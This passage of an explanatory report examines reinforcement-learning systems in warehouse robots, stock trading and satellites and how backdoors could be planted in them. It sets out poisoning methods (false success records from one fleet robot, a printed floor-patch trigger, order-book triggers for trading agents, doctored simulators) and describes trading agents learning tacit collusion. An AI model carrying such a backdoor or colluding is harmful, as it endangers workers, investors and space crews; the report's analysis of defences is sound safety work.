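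Reinforcement learning contributes to Digit's handling skills too. *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (Agility Robotics, 2025) describes a process in which people demonstrate a task by remote control and engineers refine the resulting policy with reinforcement learning and simulation. It doesn't specify which skills at GXO came from this process.

Digit is therefore in commercial use, though on a small scale. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) dates GXO's commercial contract to June 2024. If Digit moved all 100,000 totes between then and November 2025, it averaged about 200 a day. Agility had robots at nine customer sites by September 2026, and its 2025 revenue was about $1.8 million.

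### A fleet that learns together

Spot and Digit do most of their reinforcement learning before they reach a customer. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots instead kept learning as they worked. The robots shared one policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Four of the eight tasks involved restocking grocery shelves, coolers and freezers. The other four, making tea, juice and cocktails and packing shoes, took three to five minutes per attempt.

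The learning worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained the policy to imitate human demonstrations, then improved it by offline reinforcement learning on stored successes and failures.
2. The robots started work with this policy, and a human operator took over when one needed correcting.
3. Each robot uploaded its completed attempts to one shared store of experience. A successful attempt earned a reward of 1 at the end, and a failed one earned 0.
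4. A central computer trained the policy on a mixture of the old data and the new attempts.
5. After every 50 training steps, the computer sent the updated policy to all 16 robots.

The same situation can lead to very different results, and an average would hide an approach that works only occasionally. The researchers therefore had the system learn the whole spread of possible values for the recorded actions. On the long tasks, this gave a final score of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a more common method that learns a single value.

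The average score across all tasks was 0.76 with imitation alone, 0.88 after offline training, and 0.95 after four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, of new experience. The robots and objects were real, but a few hours of testing is well short of ordinary commercial use. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety while the robot is moving.

They did not test an attack, so what one corrupted robot could do to the others can only be inferred. One robot in 16 supplies about 6 per cent of the new experience, while SleeperNets needed only 0.5 per cent of training steps to plant its backdoor in the simulated merging car. An attacker who controlled one robot could put a particular sticker on a shelf, record the arm making the wrong movement and mark the attempt as a success. A false reward of 1 would look exactly like a true one, so a limit on rewards wouldn't catch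 it. The other robots would never have seen the sticker, so their experience would not contradict the false record.

The corrupted robot would also receive every new version of the policy, so the attacker could show it the sticker, check whether the policy was learning the backdoor, and adjust the false records. Most of the attackers described earlier could not do this after losing access to the training machine.

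Several things would make the attack harder than one might expect from the 6 per cent figure. The computer mixes new experience with a large store of old data, which dilutes the false records. The reward comes only at the end of an attempt, so a false success credits every movement in the attempt, including the harmless ones. A company could also inspect uploads before training on them.

In a fleet of 1,000 robots, one robot's share of the new experience would fall to 0.1 per cent. With that share, SleeperNets succeeded only 1.1 per cent of the time on the merging task, although it needed a far smaller share to succeed in some other tasks. A larger fleet is therefore harder to corrupt through one robot, but a successful attack would spread to many more machines.

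When operators take over, their corrections go into the shared store with the rest of the experience, so a dishonest operator might not need to break in to corrupt it. They could place the sticker, steer the arm badly and, if they also record the result, mark it as a success.

### A printed trigger on a real robot

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, first released in January 2026, researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University tested whether a printed sheet could set off a backdoor in a real robot. The robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3 of a kind common in research, had to reach a goal without hitting anything. Its policy received a camera image and 36 readings from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to objects in every direction.

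The trigger was a small square patch printed in colour and placed on the floor along the robot's route. In training it covered about 4 per cent of the camera image. The attacker wanted the robot to turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight towards an obstacle when the patch came into its camera view.

A floor patch changes the camera image but not the lidar readings, which depend on where the robot is. The same patch may appear beside a wall on one journey and in an open space on the next. The policy combines the image with the readings, so an attacker who trains it to respond to the patch in one place can't be sure it will respond in another.

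The Hong Kong team responded by training the robot on many versions of the patch. They produced the patches with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, varied their size and brightness, and covered parts of them. They placed the patches only in the 5 per cent of training steps that mattered most to the policy update. All the training took place in a simulator. The team then printed one of the patches and tested the policy on the physical robot.

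They compared their method with three earlier attacks, using both PPO and TRPO, an older algorithm that also limits the size of each update. "Goal reached" is the share of trials without the patch in which the robot arrived safely. "Attack success" is the share of trials with the patch in which it did what the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Goal reached, PPO | Attack success, PPO | Goal reached, TRPO | Attack success, TRPO |
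|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| New method | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

The SleeperNets attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time in its inventors' simulations, but in only about a fifth of the trials on a real robot trained with PPO. The tasks differ, but the drop is large enough to suggest that simulated success rates are poor predictors of how well attacks work on physical robots. With the new method, an attacker can recover much of the lost reliability.

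The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers do not report how many trials they ran, and the margin of error on 83.5 per cent would be about 7 points with 100 trials and about 16 with 20. They also describe an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training data and cannot change the reward, but in each round their method runs an extra update that pushes the policy directly towards the target action. An attacker would need control of the training code to do that. The earlier attacks work mainly by changing rewards, so part of the new method's advantage may come from this extra control.

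Further tests support the use of varied patches. With a single fixed design, the attack's success rate fell from 83.5 to 43.4 per cent. It was 56.7 per cent without the changes in size and brightness, and 51.6 per cent when the poisoned training steps were chosen at random. Poisoning 15 per cent of the steps raised the attack's success rate to 89.4 per cent, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6 per cent of ordinary trials. The researchers attribute the earlier attacks' failures largely to the changing lidar readings. However, none of their tests varied those readings while keeping the camera image the same, so changes in lighting and viewing angle may explain much of the difference.

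The backdoored robot's lidar was untouched and could still detect an obstacle as the robot drove towards it. A simple defence, a separate rule that stopped the robot whenever the lidar detected something close ahead, would probably have prevented the crash. It would not have prevented a wrong turn into open space or an unnecessary stop.

### From a wrong command to an injury

The learned policy in the fleet systems described above never steers a vehicle, so a wrong command could hurt someone only if the conventional planner and the vehicle's own sensors also failed. A policy that controls a robot's body is more dangerous because it could swing an arm, drop a load or make the robot fall on a person.

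The simplest protection is a barrier between robots and people. It works equally well against a programming mistake and a backdoor because it doesn't depend on the robot's software. Accounts differ on whether Digit works behind one at GXO. Nvidia describes the robots working "alongside human crews", but Steve Crowe of The Robot Report wrote that Digit was not working with or near people at the site, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, reports that earlier models had to operate behind physical barriers. The latter two accounts are more convincing because Nvidia supplies Agility's simulator and has a reason to present the deployment favourably.

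Speed limits help where barriers are impractical. A vehicle's stopping distance is:

d = vt + v² / 2a

In this formula, v is the vehicle's speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. With a delay of a quarter of a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second needs 1.5 metres to stop, while one moving at half a metre per second needs about 19 centimetres. The slower vehicle also hits with a sixteenth of the energy. The speed limit has to be enforced outside the learned policy, as it was in the TurtleBot3 experiment, where separate software capped the robot's speed at 0.22 metres per second. A similar limit on motor force can stop a compromised arm from crushing someone, though it won't stop the arm from dropping something heavy.

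An emergency stop works well on a wheeled vehicle, which can brake and stand still. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so cutting the power to its motors may make it fall. If it drops a 23-kilogram tote from one metre, the tote lands with about 220 joules of energy, roughly the same as a bowling ball dropped from three metres. A person also has to notice the danger and press the button, which may take longer than the fall.

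Agility wants to remove the barriers. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a customer can't put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. The company unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and was still developing it in November. Safety software is meant to make the new model stop or sit down when it detects people nearby. The robot will also lift about 50 pounds (23 kilograms), up from 35. Claims Journal notes that legged robots are less predictable near people than similar wheeled ones.

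With the barriers gone, people's safety will depend partly on software that an attacker might be able to reach. It will therefore matter whether the safety software has its own sensors and computer or shares them with the walking policy.

Agility's record so far is weak evidence about that risk. By September 2026 its robots had worked for more than 65,000 hours, about what 33 full-time employees work in a year. That is too few hours to measure the rate of rare, serious injuries, and the earlier models were supposed to be behind barriers.

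Safety standards do not yet adequately cover legged robots either. According to a proposal for a new international standard by BSI, the British standards body, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must balance actively, the standards for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around, and another robot standard does not apply to industrial sites. The new standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026.

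Rules for other mobile robots are further along in the United States. ANSI, the national standards institute, lists a three-part standard that covers the robots, their installation and, since 2026, the duties of the companies that use them. In June, ISO was still drafting its own standard for such robots. Crowe reports that most makers of humanoids have been using standards for other industrial robots as a starting point.

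## Stock trading

A trading agent could harm people through its effect on prices, and no physical barrier could protect them from that. Those people include the client whose order it handles, the traders on the other side and anyone else buying or selling the same share. How much damage it could do depends largely on whether it decides what to buy or only carries out someone else's order. The systems that companies have publicly described using in live stock markets only carry out orders.

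### Choosing what to buy, and buying it

Kabbani and Duman's agent decided how many shares of each company to hold. They tested it on past prices, which its trades couldn't affect, just as a car can't affect recorded traffic. Hedge funds may well use similar agents without saying so.

Execution means carrying out a trade after the decision to make it. Suppose a pension fund wants 200,000 shares by the end of the afternoon. Buying them all at once will drive up the price, but the price may also rise while the broker waits. Execution suits reinforcement learning because it involves many small decisions and has a clear measure of success.

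The agent's trades have to move prices during training, so researchers build simulated markets. Hafsi and Vittori (2024), in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning*, used ABIDES, in which many simulated traders respond to one another. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) instead used a formula for how each trade moves the price.

The better of that paper's two agents, both trained with PPO, paid 2.13 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) more than the price when an order arrived. A standard strategy, which spreads purchases in line with market volume, paid 5.23 basis points more. The test covered 4,900 orders worth $21 billion, so the difference comes to about $6.5 million. The paper reports only that its formula explained more than 2 per cent of the variation in fresh data. A low figure is normal because short-term prices are mostly noise, but savings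 in a live market could be quite different.

### Nasdaq's learned waiting time

The best-documented live system belongs to the Nasdaq exchange and makes a very small decision. Nasdaq's Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, is a hidden order for patient investors. It trades halfway between the best buying and selling prices in the US market, but only after a short wait, which protects it from fast traders who act just before a price changes. The wait was half a second in 2018 and 10 milliseconds from 2020.

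In *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023), the SEC, which regulates US markets, allowed Nasdaq to use a learned policy to set how long certain orders wait before they can trade. Every 30 seconds, the policy uses 142 measurements of recent trading in a share to raise or lower that share's wait by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds, or leave it unchanged. The wait must stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds. The policy does not control which share to trade, how many or at what price.

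Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes*, explain how Nasdaq trained it. They used a variant of DQN in a simulator built from early 2022 orders in 380 securities. In simplified form, the reward is:

r = λ × (markout at 10 ms − agent's markout) + (1 − λ) × (agent's fill rate − fill rate at 10 ms)

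The fill rate is the proportion of ordered shares that trade. The markout is how far the price moves in the second after a trade, and smaller is better because a big move means one side traded at a bad moment. The weight λ balances the two aims. The white paper prints the two markouts in the opposite order, which would reward worse trades. This is presumably a misprint, since the trained agent cut markouts by 11.4 per cent and raised fill rates by 20.3 per cent in simulation.

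The simulated improvement didn't appear immediately in live trading. Nasdaq finished introducing the system in mid-May 2024, and its monthly figures show that fill rates for all seven order sizes were lower in May than in March. For the smallest orders, the rate fell from 86 to 80 per cent. Comparing two months isn't enough to establish that the policy caused the fall.

According to a later SEC notice, Nasdaq's planned night session will reject M-ELO orders. This indicates that the order type is still in the rulebook, but it doesn't establish whether the learned policy still sets the waiting time.

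An attacker who planted a backdoor in this policy could do little with it on average. Nasdaq estimated that cutting the wait from 500 to 10 milliseconds would change markouts by a tenth of a basis point, or $10 on a million-dollar trade. The attacker would do better by shortening the wait just before a price moved. A separate fixed rule limits this. If a share's price has swung unusually widely in the past three seconds, it raises the wait to 12 milliseconds for at least three quarters of a second, whatever the policy has chosen. However, the rule can respond only once the price has started to move.

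The SEC thought that manipulating the waiting time would probably be "an extremely complex undertaking", partly because the policy has so many inputs. This is a good argument that outsiders would struggle to manipulate an uncompromised policy, but it is less reassuring about a backdoor, since a trigger could depend on only a few of the 142 inputs.

Nasdaq also said that it would retrain the policy every week and use the new version only if it performed better. A stealthy backdoor could pass that test, which measures ordinary performance. Nasdaq promised to keep every past version, which would be more useful to investigators because they could compare the versions from before and after a suspected attack.

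### Aiden and JPMorgan's order placement

Royal Bank of Canada's trading system, Aiden, controls considerably more than Nasdaq's. RBC Borealis' *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, an article from the bank's AI laboratory, sets out the design:

- **Observations:** several hundred figures drawn from the order book, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price, and from Aiden's own recent actions and the shares it still has to trade.
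- **Actions:** levels of aggressiveness, from trading immediately at the price on offer to withdrawing existing orders and waiting. Separate software turns the chosen level into an actual order.
- **Reward:** the difference between the price Aiden achieves and the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the average price of all trades in the share over the period.

The network has a memory because a single snapshot of the order book doesn't show everything that matters. RBC trains it with PPO in a market simulated from historical data, and can speed up training by having several agents compete.

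RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* instead describes a system that learns "from its experiences in the market" and adjusts in real time. The two accounts may be compatible, because a network with a memory can respond to new conditions without changing its weights. The distinction matters for security because if Aiden's weights kept changing in response to live trades, other traders could influence its training by trading with it.

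RBC Capital Markets (2022) says the platform launched in 2020 and announces a second algorithm, which aims to stay close to the price at the moment an order arrives. WatersTechnology's *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* reports that Aiden is live for shares and that the bank plans to extend the technology to currencies and interest rates. A promotional article in The Trade says the VWAP version is available to British and European clients.

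Aiden's execution algorithms are probably still running in 2026, but how many orders they handle is unclear. RBC's *Artificial intelligence* page presents Aiden as an electronic trading platform that uses deep reinforcement learning. Its current use in trading is harder to confirm because the name now covers much more. In October 2026, RBC said that all 8,000 of its capital markets employees had the Aiden platform, and gave drafting research reports and preparing meetings as examples of its use.

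JPMorgan has used reinforcement learning for a similar job. *Idiosyncrasies and Challenges of Data Driven Learning in Electronic Trading* (2018), a paper by the bank's researchers, reports that the bank was running the second generation of a system for placing limit orders, which specify the worst price a trader will accept. The system had a restricted set of actions and combined policies trained on short-term tasks. The paper is good evidence that the bank fielded such a system, but because it is eight years old, it is weak evidence about what the bank runs now.

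### What a planted action would cost

Suppose an execution agent has to buy 20,000 shares in an hour. Halfway through, it has 10,000 left to buy, and its observations include the offers below. The first two rows follow an illustration by RBC Borealis, and the rest are invented.

| Price | Shares on offer | Cost above $166.00 a share |
|---|---|---|
| $166.00 | 500 | $0 |
| $166.01 | 250 | $2.50 |
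| $166.02 | 1,250 | $25.00 |
| $166.10 | 3,000 | $300.00 |
| $166.30 | 5,000 | $1,500.00 |

A patient agent buys a few hundred shares at a time as new sellers arrive. If it pays $166.02 on average, the 10,000 shares cost $200 more than they would at $166.00. If the attacker's target action is to buy everything at once, the agent takes every offer in the table and pays $1,827.50 more than the shares would cost at $166.00. The backdoor then costs the client an extra $1,627.50, or about 10 basis points.

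The sellers at the two highest prices receive most of this money, and the attacker can be one of them. If the attacker sells the 5,000 shares at $166.30 and buys them back at $166.02 once the price has settled, the profit is $1,400 before fees. Other people who buy before the price settles also pay too much, while anyone who sells gains. Programs that treat a jump in price as a sign of demand may start buying too, which would spread the loss further.

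The attacker also needs a way to present the trigger. The SleeperNets test on Bitcoin trading did this by switching on an artificial field in the data. An order book is more convenient for an attacker, because anyone with a trading account can add offers to it. A pattern of odd-sized offers might serve as the trigger, but a system like Aiden converts the order book into summary figures, which could make the pattern unrecognizable.

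Against a VWAP of $166.02, the bad purchase costs about 16 cents a share too much, but the reward doesn't capture the full loss because the agent's own trades are part of the VWAP. If they make up a tenth of the hour's volume, they raise the benchmark by about 1.6 cents, and the reward understates the loss by a tenth.

A patient attacker could take much less each time. One extra basis point on the orders in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* would cost $2.1 million in total, but only about $430 on an average order. If ordinary price movements typically make the cost of an order vary by 50 basis points, a broker would need about 10,000 orders to distinguish that extra basis point from luck. Even then, the most likely explanation would be a slightly worse algorithm.

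The broker has a simple defence against the more obvious version, which is to cap the price at $166.05 in the software that writes the orders. The agent can then buy only 2,000 of the shares, for a total of $27.50 more than they would cost at $166.00 each. The offer to buy the other 8,000 stays in the order book, where other traders can see it, so it may still push the price up a little.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

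Faulty trading software can lose far more than this when nothing limits it. The best-known case happened at the US broker Knight Capital and involved neither reinforcement learning nor an attacker. The SEC reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones, but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

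In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. While trying to fix the fault, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which revived Power Peg on those as well. Knight needed emergency investment and merged with another trading firm the following year.

Like a backdoor, the old function lay dormant until an ordinary-looking signal triggered it. Knight's engineers could eventually find and delete the code responsible, but a backdoor in a neural network is not a line of code that can be deleted, so a firm would probably have to withdraw the whole policy.

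The loss grew so large because Knight's systems had no runtime check to stop orders when the account that collected the unwanted shares passed its $2 million position limit. If the limit had worked, a 10 per cent fall in the value of a full position would have cost $200,000. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes.

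Exchanges have their own protections. Trades in the shares of most large US companies must stay within 5 per cent of the average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 index can pause the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes it for the day.

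These halts give people time to switch off a broken program, though they also prevent investors who urgently need to sell from doing so. They do not protect against small thefts like the one in the worked example, where the planted purchase moved the price by less than 0.2 per cent.

### Agents that learn to hold back

Trading agents may also harm other investors even when nobody has tampered with them and their training has worked as intended. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several agents had private information about an asset's value. The agents learned to trade as if they had agreed to be less aggressive, although they couldn't communicate and their reward included no term for cooperation.

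An invented example shows how traders can earn more by buying less. Two traders know that a share is worth 90 cents more than its current price, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by one cent. If they compete, each buys 3,000 shares and makes $900. If each buys only 2,250, the price rises less and each makes $1,012.50. But if one of them then buys 3,375 instead, that trader makes about $1,139 and the other makes $759. So the two will keep holding back only if something discourages each of them from buying more.

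Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways collusion between trading agents can last. When prices contain little noise, an agent can infer from an unexpected price that another has traded too heavily. The agents learn to respond by trading heavily themselves for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. When prices are noisy, they can't detect cheating this way, but a flaw in their learning has a similar effect. An agent that trades heavily and has bad luck lowers its estimate of how profitable heavy trading is, and may never try it again. If all the agents learn like this, they become too cautious.

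The other investors lose. In the invented example, the price rises by 60 cents when the traders compete but only 45 when they hold back, so the price reflects less of what the share is worth. Dou, Goldstein and Ji also found that markets could become less liquid, meaning that trades of a given size move prices more.

The main objection is that the simulated agents are much simpler than real trading systems. They keep a table of estimated values for a small number of situations, need a very large number of rounds to settle on a strategy, and all learn the same way in a market whose rules don't change. A real firm could enter with a different algorithm and take the profits the others had left.

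Research on shop prices gives this objection some support. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that simulated sellers charged high prices when they learned only from the prices they had tried, but competed when they also worked out what other prices would have earned. So collusion may depend on fairly narrow design choices. But if many firms bought the same trading system from one supplier, their agents could be as alike as those in the simulation.

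In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that trading models could collude or manipulate markets without anyone intending it. It added that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. The 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which supervises US brokers, lists badly designed rewards among the risks of AI agents, because an agent pursuing them might harm investors or markets.

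Proving collusion would be difficult under US competition law, which generally requires an agreement between the firms. Agents that separately learn to hold back have made no such agreement, and their owners may not know that the agents are holding back.

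## Satellites and space traffic

Competing satellite operators have to coordinate because a collision between two satellites scatters debris that endangers other operators' satellites. They have automated much of this work, but there is no public evidence that any of them uses reinforcement learning for it. The learned policies known to have flown in space ran in short tests, where they turned a small satellite and moved a robot inside the International Space Station.

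### How satellites avoid one another

Many operators predict the paths of their satellites and upload the forecasts to Space-Track.org, a US military website. Every eight hours, a US military unit checks the forecasts and its own tracking data for objects that will pass close together, and warns the operators. *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints* (2026) counts a forecast distance of less than 5 kilometres as a close approach, in line with US practice. Its simulated satellites plan their response during the 24 hours before the close approach.

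Few close approaches are likely to end in a collision. Nobody knows exactly where either object is, so the operator estimates the probability of a collision from the forecast distance and its uncertainty. SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet satellites, moves a satellite when that probability exceeds 3 in 10 million. In a July report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000.

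This caution helps explain why Starlink made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. That was 39 per cent more than in the previous six months. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* counts more than 355,000 over the year. SpaceX's rates per satellite imply an average fleet of about 9,800. Tesla North's *Space Is Getting Crowded* (2026) puts Starlink at about 65 per cent of all working spacecraft in January, which would make the world total then roughly 14,500.

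If every manoeuvre had avoided a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, skipping all of them would have caused 0.06 collisions on average. The true figure is probably higher, since some risks must have been well above the threshold.

Moving early saves fuel. The standard equations for how a satellite moves relative to a point on its original orbit, which Dolan and colleagues used in their simulator, are:

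ẍ = 3ω²x + 2ωẏ

ÿ = −2ωẋ

Here x is the satellite's height above the original orbit, y is how far ahead it is, and ω is how fast it circles the Earth. One dot means a speed and two mean an acceleration. If a thruster gives the satellite an extra forward speed v, its forward speed becomes v − 2ωx by the second equation, and the first becomes ẍ = 2ωv − ω²x. The height therefore oscillates around an average of 2v/ω, and the average forward speed is v − 4v = −3v. The satellite falls behind because the push lifts it into a higher, slower orbit.

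A push of one centimetre per second moves the satellite about 2.6 kilometres in a day, but only about 170 metres in a single orbit of 95 minutes. An operator who waits until the last orbit needs a push about 15 times as large to move it the same 2.6 kilometres.

Operators also have to agree on who moves, since two satellites could still collide if both move. When another company's satellite crosses Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually lets that company act first and takes over responsibility closer to the encounter, so it can still move its own satellite if the other company hasn't acted. SpaceX complains that many operators, especially Chinese and Russian ones, publish poor forecasts or none. It has a commercial interest in this complaint, because it wants the regulator to impose on competitors the reporting duties it has itself.

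### Ten satellites in a simulator

Rathbun and colleagues cited Dolan and colleagues' study as their evidence of large-scale adoption in space traffic. Each simulated satellite receives its own position and velocity, its goal's position, and the relative position and velocity of any satellite or debris within sensing range. It also receives the goals of nearby satellites that share them. A neural network summarises this information, and the policy outputs a thrust.

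At each step, a satellite's reward is:

r = −(distance to goal) − 5 if it collides + 5 if it is at its goal

The team's reward is the sum of all the satellites' rewards, so hitting a piece of debris lowers it about as much as one satellite reaching its goal a step late. The simulation also continues after a crash. When a policy trained with three satellites controlled ten, all ten reached their goals in 96 per cent of runs, but each satellite averaged 1.41 collisions in about an hour, compared with 0.36 when the policy controlled three. A real operator could not accept either figure, even allowing for the crowded test area. Dolan and colleagues tested their policies only in simulation, and they leave larger collision penalties and safety guarantees for future work.

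### What has flown

The US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned policy on Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the space station, on 27 May 2025. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer*, describe the test as the first use of reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot in space, as far as they know. Astrobee is a cube about 30 centimetres wide that moves through the air with electric fans. The researchers trained the policy in simulation with PPO, rewarding it for getting closer to a target position and penalising high speed.

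In about seven minutes, the policy attempted eight manoeuvres, including undocking, turning and docking again. It was less accurate than Astrobee's standard controller. The first docking attempt failed, possibly because the robot's position estimate was wrong. Separate software detected that the error was too large and switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

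On 30 October 2025, a team from the University of Würzburg used a learned policy to turn InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier project tried this on a European satellite, but its full learned controller never got beyond simulation and ground tests. The Würzburg team trained their policy entirely in simulation, using a variant of PPO. Once a second, the policy sets the torque on three spinning wheels inside the satellite, which turn the satellite in the opposite direction but can't change its orbit.

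In the first test, the satellite took 114 seconds to settle within one degree of its target. In December, an improved version of the learned controller reached that accuracy in all seven turns of a test sequence, while the satellite's conventional controller did so in three. Nobody had tuned the conventional controller for high performance, so the comparison overstates the learned controller's advantage.

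Djebko and colleagues constrain the policy with separate software they call a Safety Cage, which limits the wheels and switches the policy off if the satellite spins faster than 20 degrees per second. The policy is a file of about 105 kilobytes, and operators can load a different one by radio command. This makes experiments easy, but someone who gained control of the command link might also replace the policy without interfering with its training.

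Two reports from August 2026 may describe further progress. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) covers an "AI pilot" tested aboard a satellite in low Earth orbit. Darth Sahara's *Военные США впервые передали управление спутником искусственному интеллекту прямо на орбите* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that a neural network controlled which way a US military satellite pointed. Developers can train neural networks in many ways, so neither report is evidence of reinforcement learning.

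Lu, Geng and colleagues reviewed 203 papers available by October 2026 for *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) and found that the evidence was still "predominantly simulation-based". The flight demonstrations they discuss, on InnoCube and Astrobee, were pilots by the grades used earlier, while learned collision avoidance remains simulation only.

That assessment would change if Starlink's automatic collision avoidance used reinforcement learning, but whether it does is unknown. SpaceX's report mentions an "onboard collision avoidance system" but no learning method. Ordinary software can apply the rule it describes, a probability threshold with extra distance criteria, though SpaceX could still be using a learned policy to choose the direction and size of each maneuver.

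### What a compromised policy could do

Wasting fuel would be the easiest sabotage to hide, and a satellite that runs out early can no longer avoid collisions. Starlink satellites average about 42 avoidance manoeuvres a year, and one unnecessary manoeuvre a month would raise that to 54. The extra manoeuvres might not look suspicious, since the fleet's total rose by 39 per cent in six months without any known attack.

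A backdoor could also make the policy ignore a collision warning. At the industry's usual threshold, ignoring one warning leads to a collision about once in 10,000 times, so the attacker would have to wait for an unusually dangerous approach or repeat the sabotage many times.

Deliberately hitting something is harder than it sounds, because the attacker doesn't know exactly where the two objects are either. If the satellite aims straight at its target, the chance of a hit is roughly:

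p = R² / 2σ²

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects and σ is the uncertainty in their relative position, in each direction across the path. If R is 5 metres and σ is 100 metres, which are invented but plausible values, the chance of a collision is 1 in 800. If σ is 10 metres, the chance is about 12 per cent. One satellite would probably miss in either case, but if 800 satellites shared the same compromised policy and each aimed at a different object, there would be about one collision on average even with σ at 100 metres.

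The attacker could plant the backdoor through a doctored simulator, since training in orbit is impractical. The trigger might then arrive in another operator's published forecast. SpaceX says it already sees forecasts with physically impossible paths, so a strange forecast wouldn't necessarily look like an attack. With a policy like Dolan and colleagues', the trigger could also arrive as a false goal announced by a satellite. In their tests, sharing goals more than doubled the success rate after some changes of plan, so operators would have a good reason to keep goal sharing enabled.

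A collision would endanger many more people than the two operators. In 2009, a working communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, at an altitude of about 790 kilometres, where debris can stay in orbit for decades. *Optimizing Mission Planning for Multi-Debris Rendezvous Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more than 30,000 catalogued objects in orbit and millions of fragments smaller than a centimetre. It warns that debris could set off a cascade of collisions that restricts access to space for decades.

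Debris clears from lower orbits much faster. SpaceX estimated that a satellite that failed at 463 kilometres in June would fall into the atmosphere in about ten months. But crewed space stations also fly in lower orbits. Starlink satellites start at about 300 kilometres and work above the International Space Station, so they pass through its altitude on the way up and on the way down. SpaceX shares their planned paths with NASA for this reason. A one-gram fragment that hits a station at 10 kilometres per second has as much energy as a one-tonne car at 36 kilometres per hour. Station crews therefore face the most direct danger, while people on the ground could lose satellite services such as navigation and weather forecasts.

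### Approval, screening and the time they need

Orbital motion is much easier to predict than road traffic, which makes a compromised manoeuvre policy easier to check than a compromised driving policy. A conventional program can recalculate the probability of collision for each manoeuvre the policy proposes and reject any that increase it. This check requires accurate positions for the other objects but no learned model.

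Human approval works for an operator with a few satellites and a day's warning. At Starlink's rate, one person working around the clock would have 76 seconds to assess each manoeuvre, so people could realistically review only unusual cases. Short radio contact also limits human approval. InnoCube's ground station could reach the satellite for at most about 12 minutes per pass. *Space AI* (2025) suggests that when time or contact is short, a satellite may have to act by itself within limits people approved in advance. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) presents moving the decision to the spacecraft as the main aim of using reinforcement learning.

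The US military's screening is useful because it shares neither software nor sensors with the policy. If an operator uploads a planned manoeuvre that would take its satellite towards another, the screening can show the danger before the thruster fires. But it can't stop a satellite from departing from its published plan, and a manoeuvre chosen a few hours before a close approach may happen before the next eight-hourly check. Newly launched satellites can go unscreened for anywhere from a day to several weeks.

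These arrangements sometimes fail even without an attacker. SpaceX recorded 22 cases in six months in which a satellite did not reduce collision risk as intended. In 19 of them, the forecast for the other object was late or unreliable. In the remaining three, a Space-Track outage delayed the warning.

A limit on thrust gives operators more time to respond to a compromised policy. If separate software limited changes in a satellite's speed to one centimetre per second per orbit, the policy could move it at most 170 metres from its expected position by the end of the first orbit, and the operator could still correct its course. The same limit would also prevent a large emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision, so the operator would need a way to lift it that the policy couldn't use.

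Switching off a suspect policy is safe only if the satellite doesn't need to act. InnoCube can be left to tumble because the solar panels on its long sides keep it charging. A satellite on a collision course has to move, so a check that shut down its policy shortly before the close approach could cause the collision the attacker wanted. Astrobee's arrangement, in which a conventional controller takes over, suits collision avoidance better, provided that the controller can plan an avoidance maneuver itself and still has time to carry it out.

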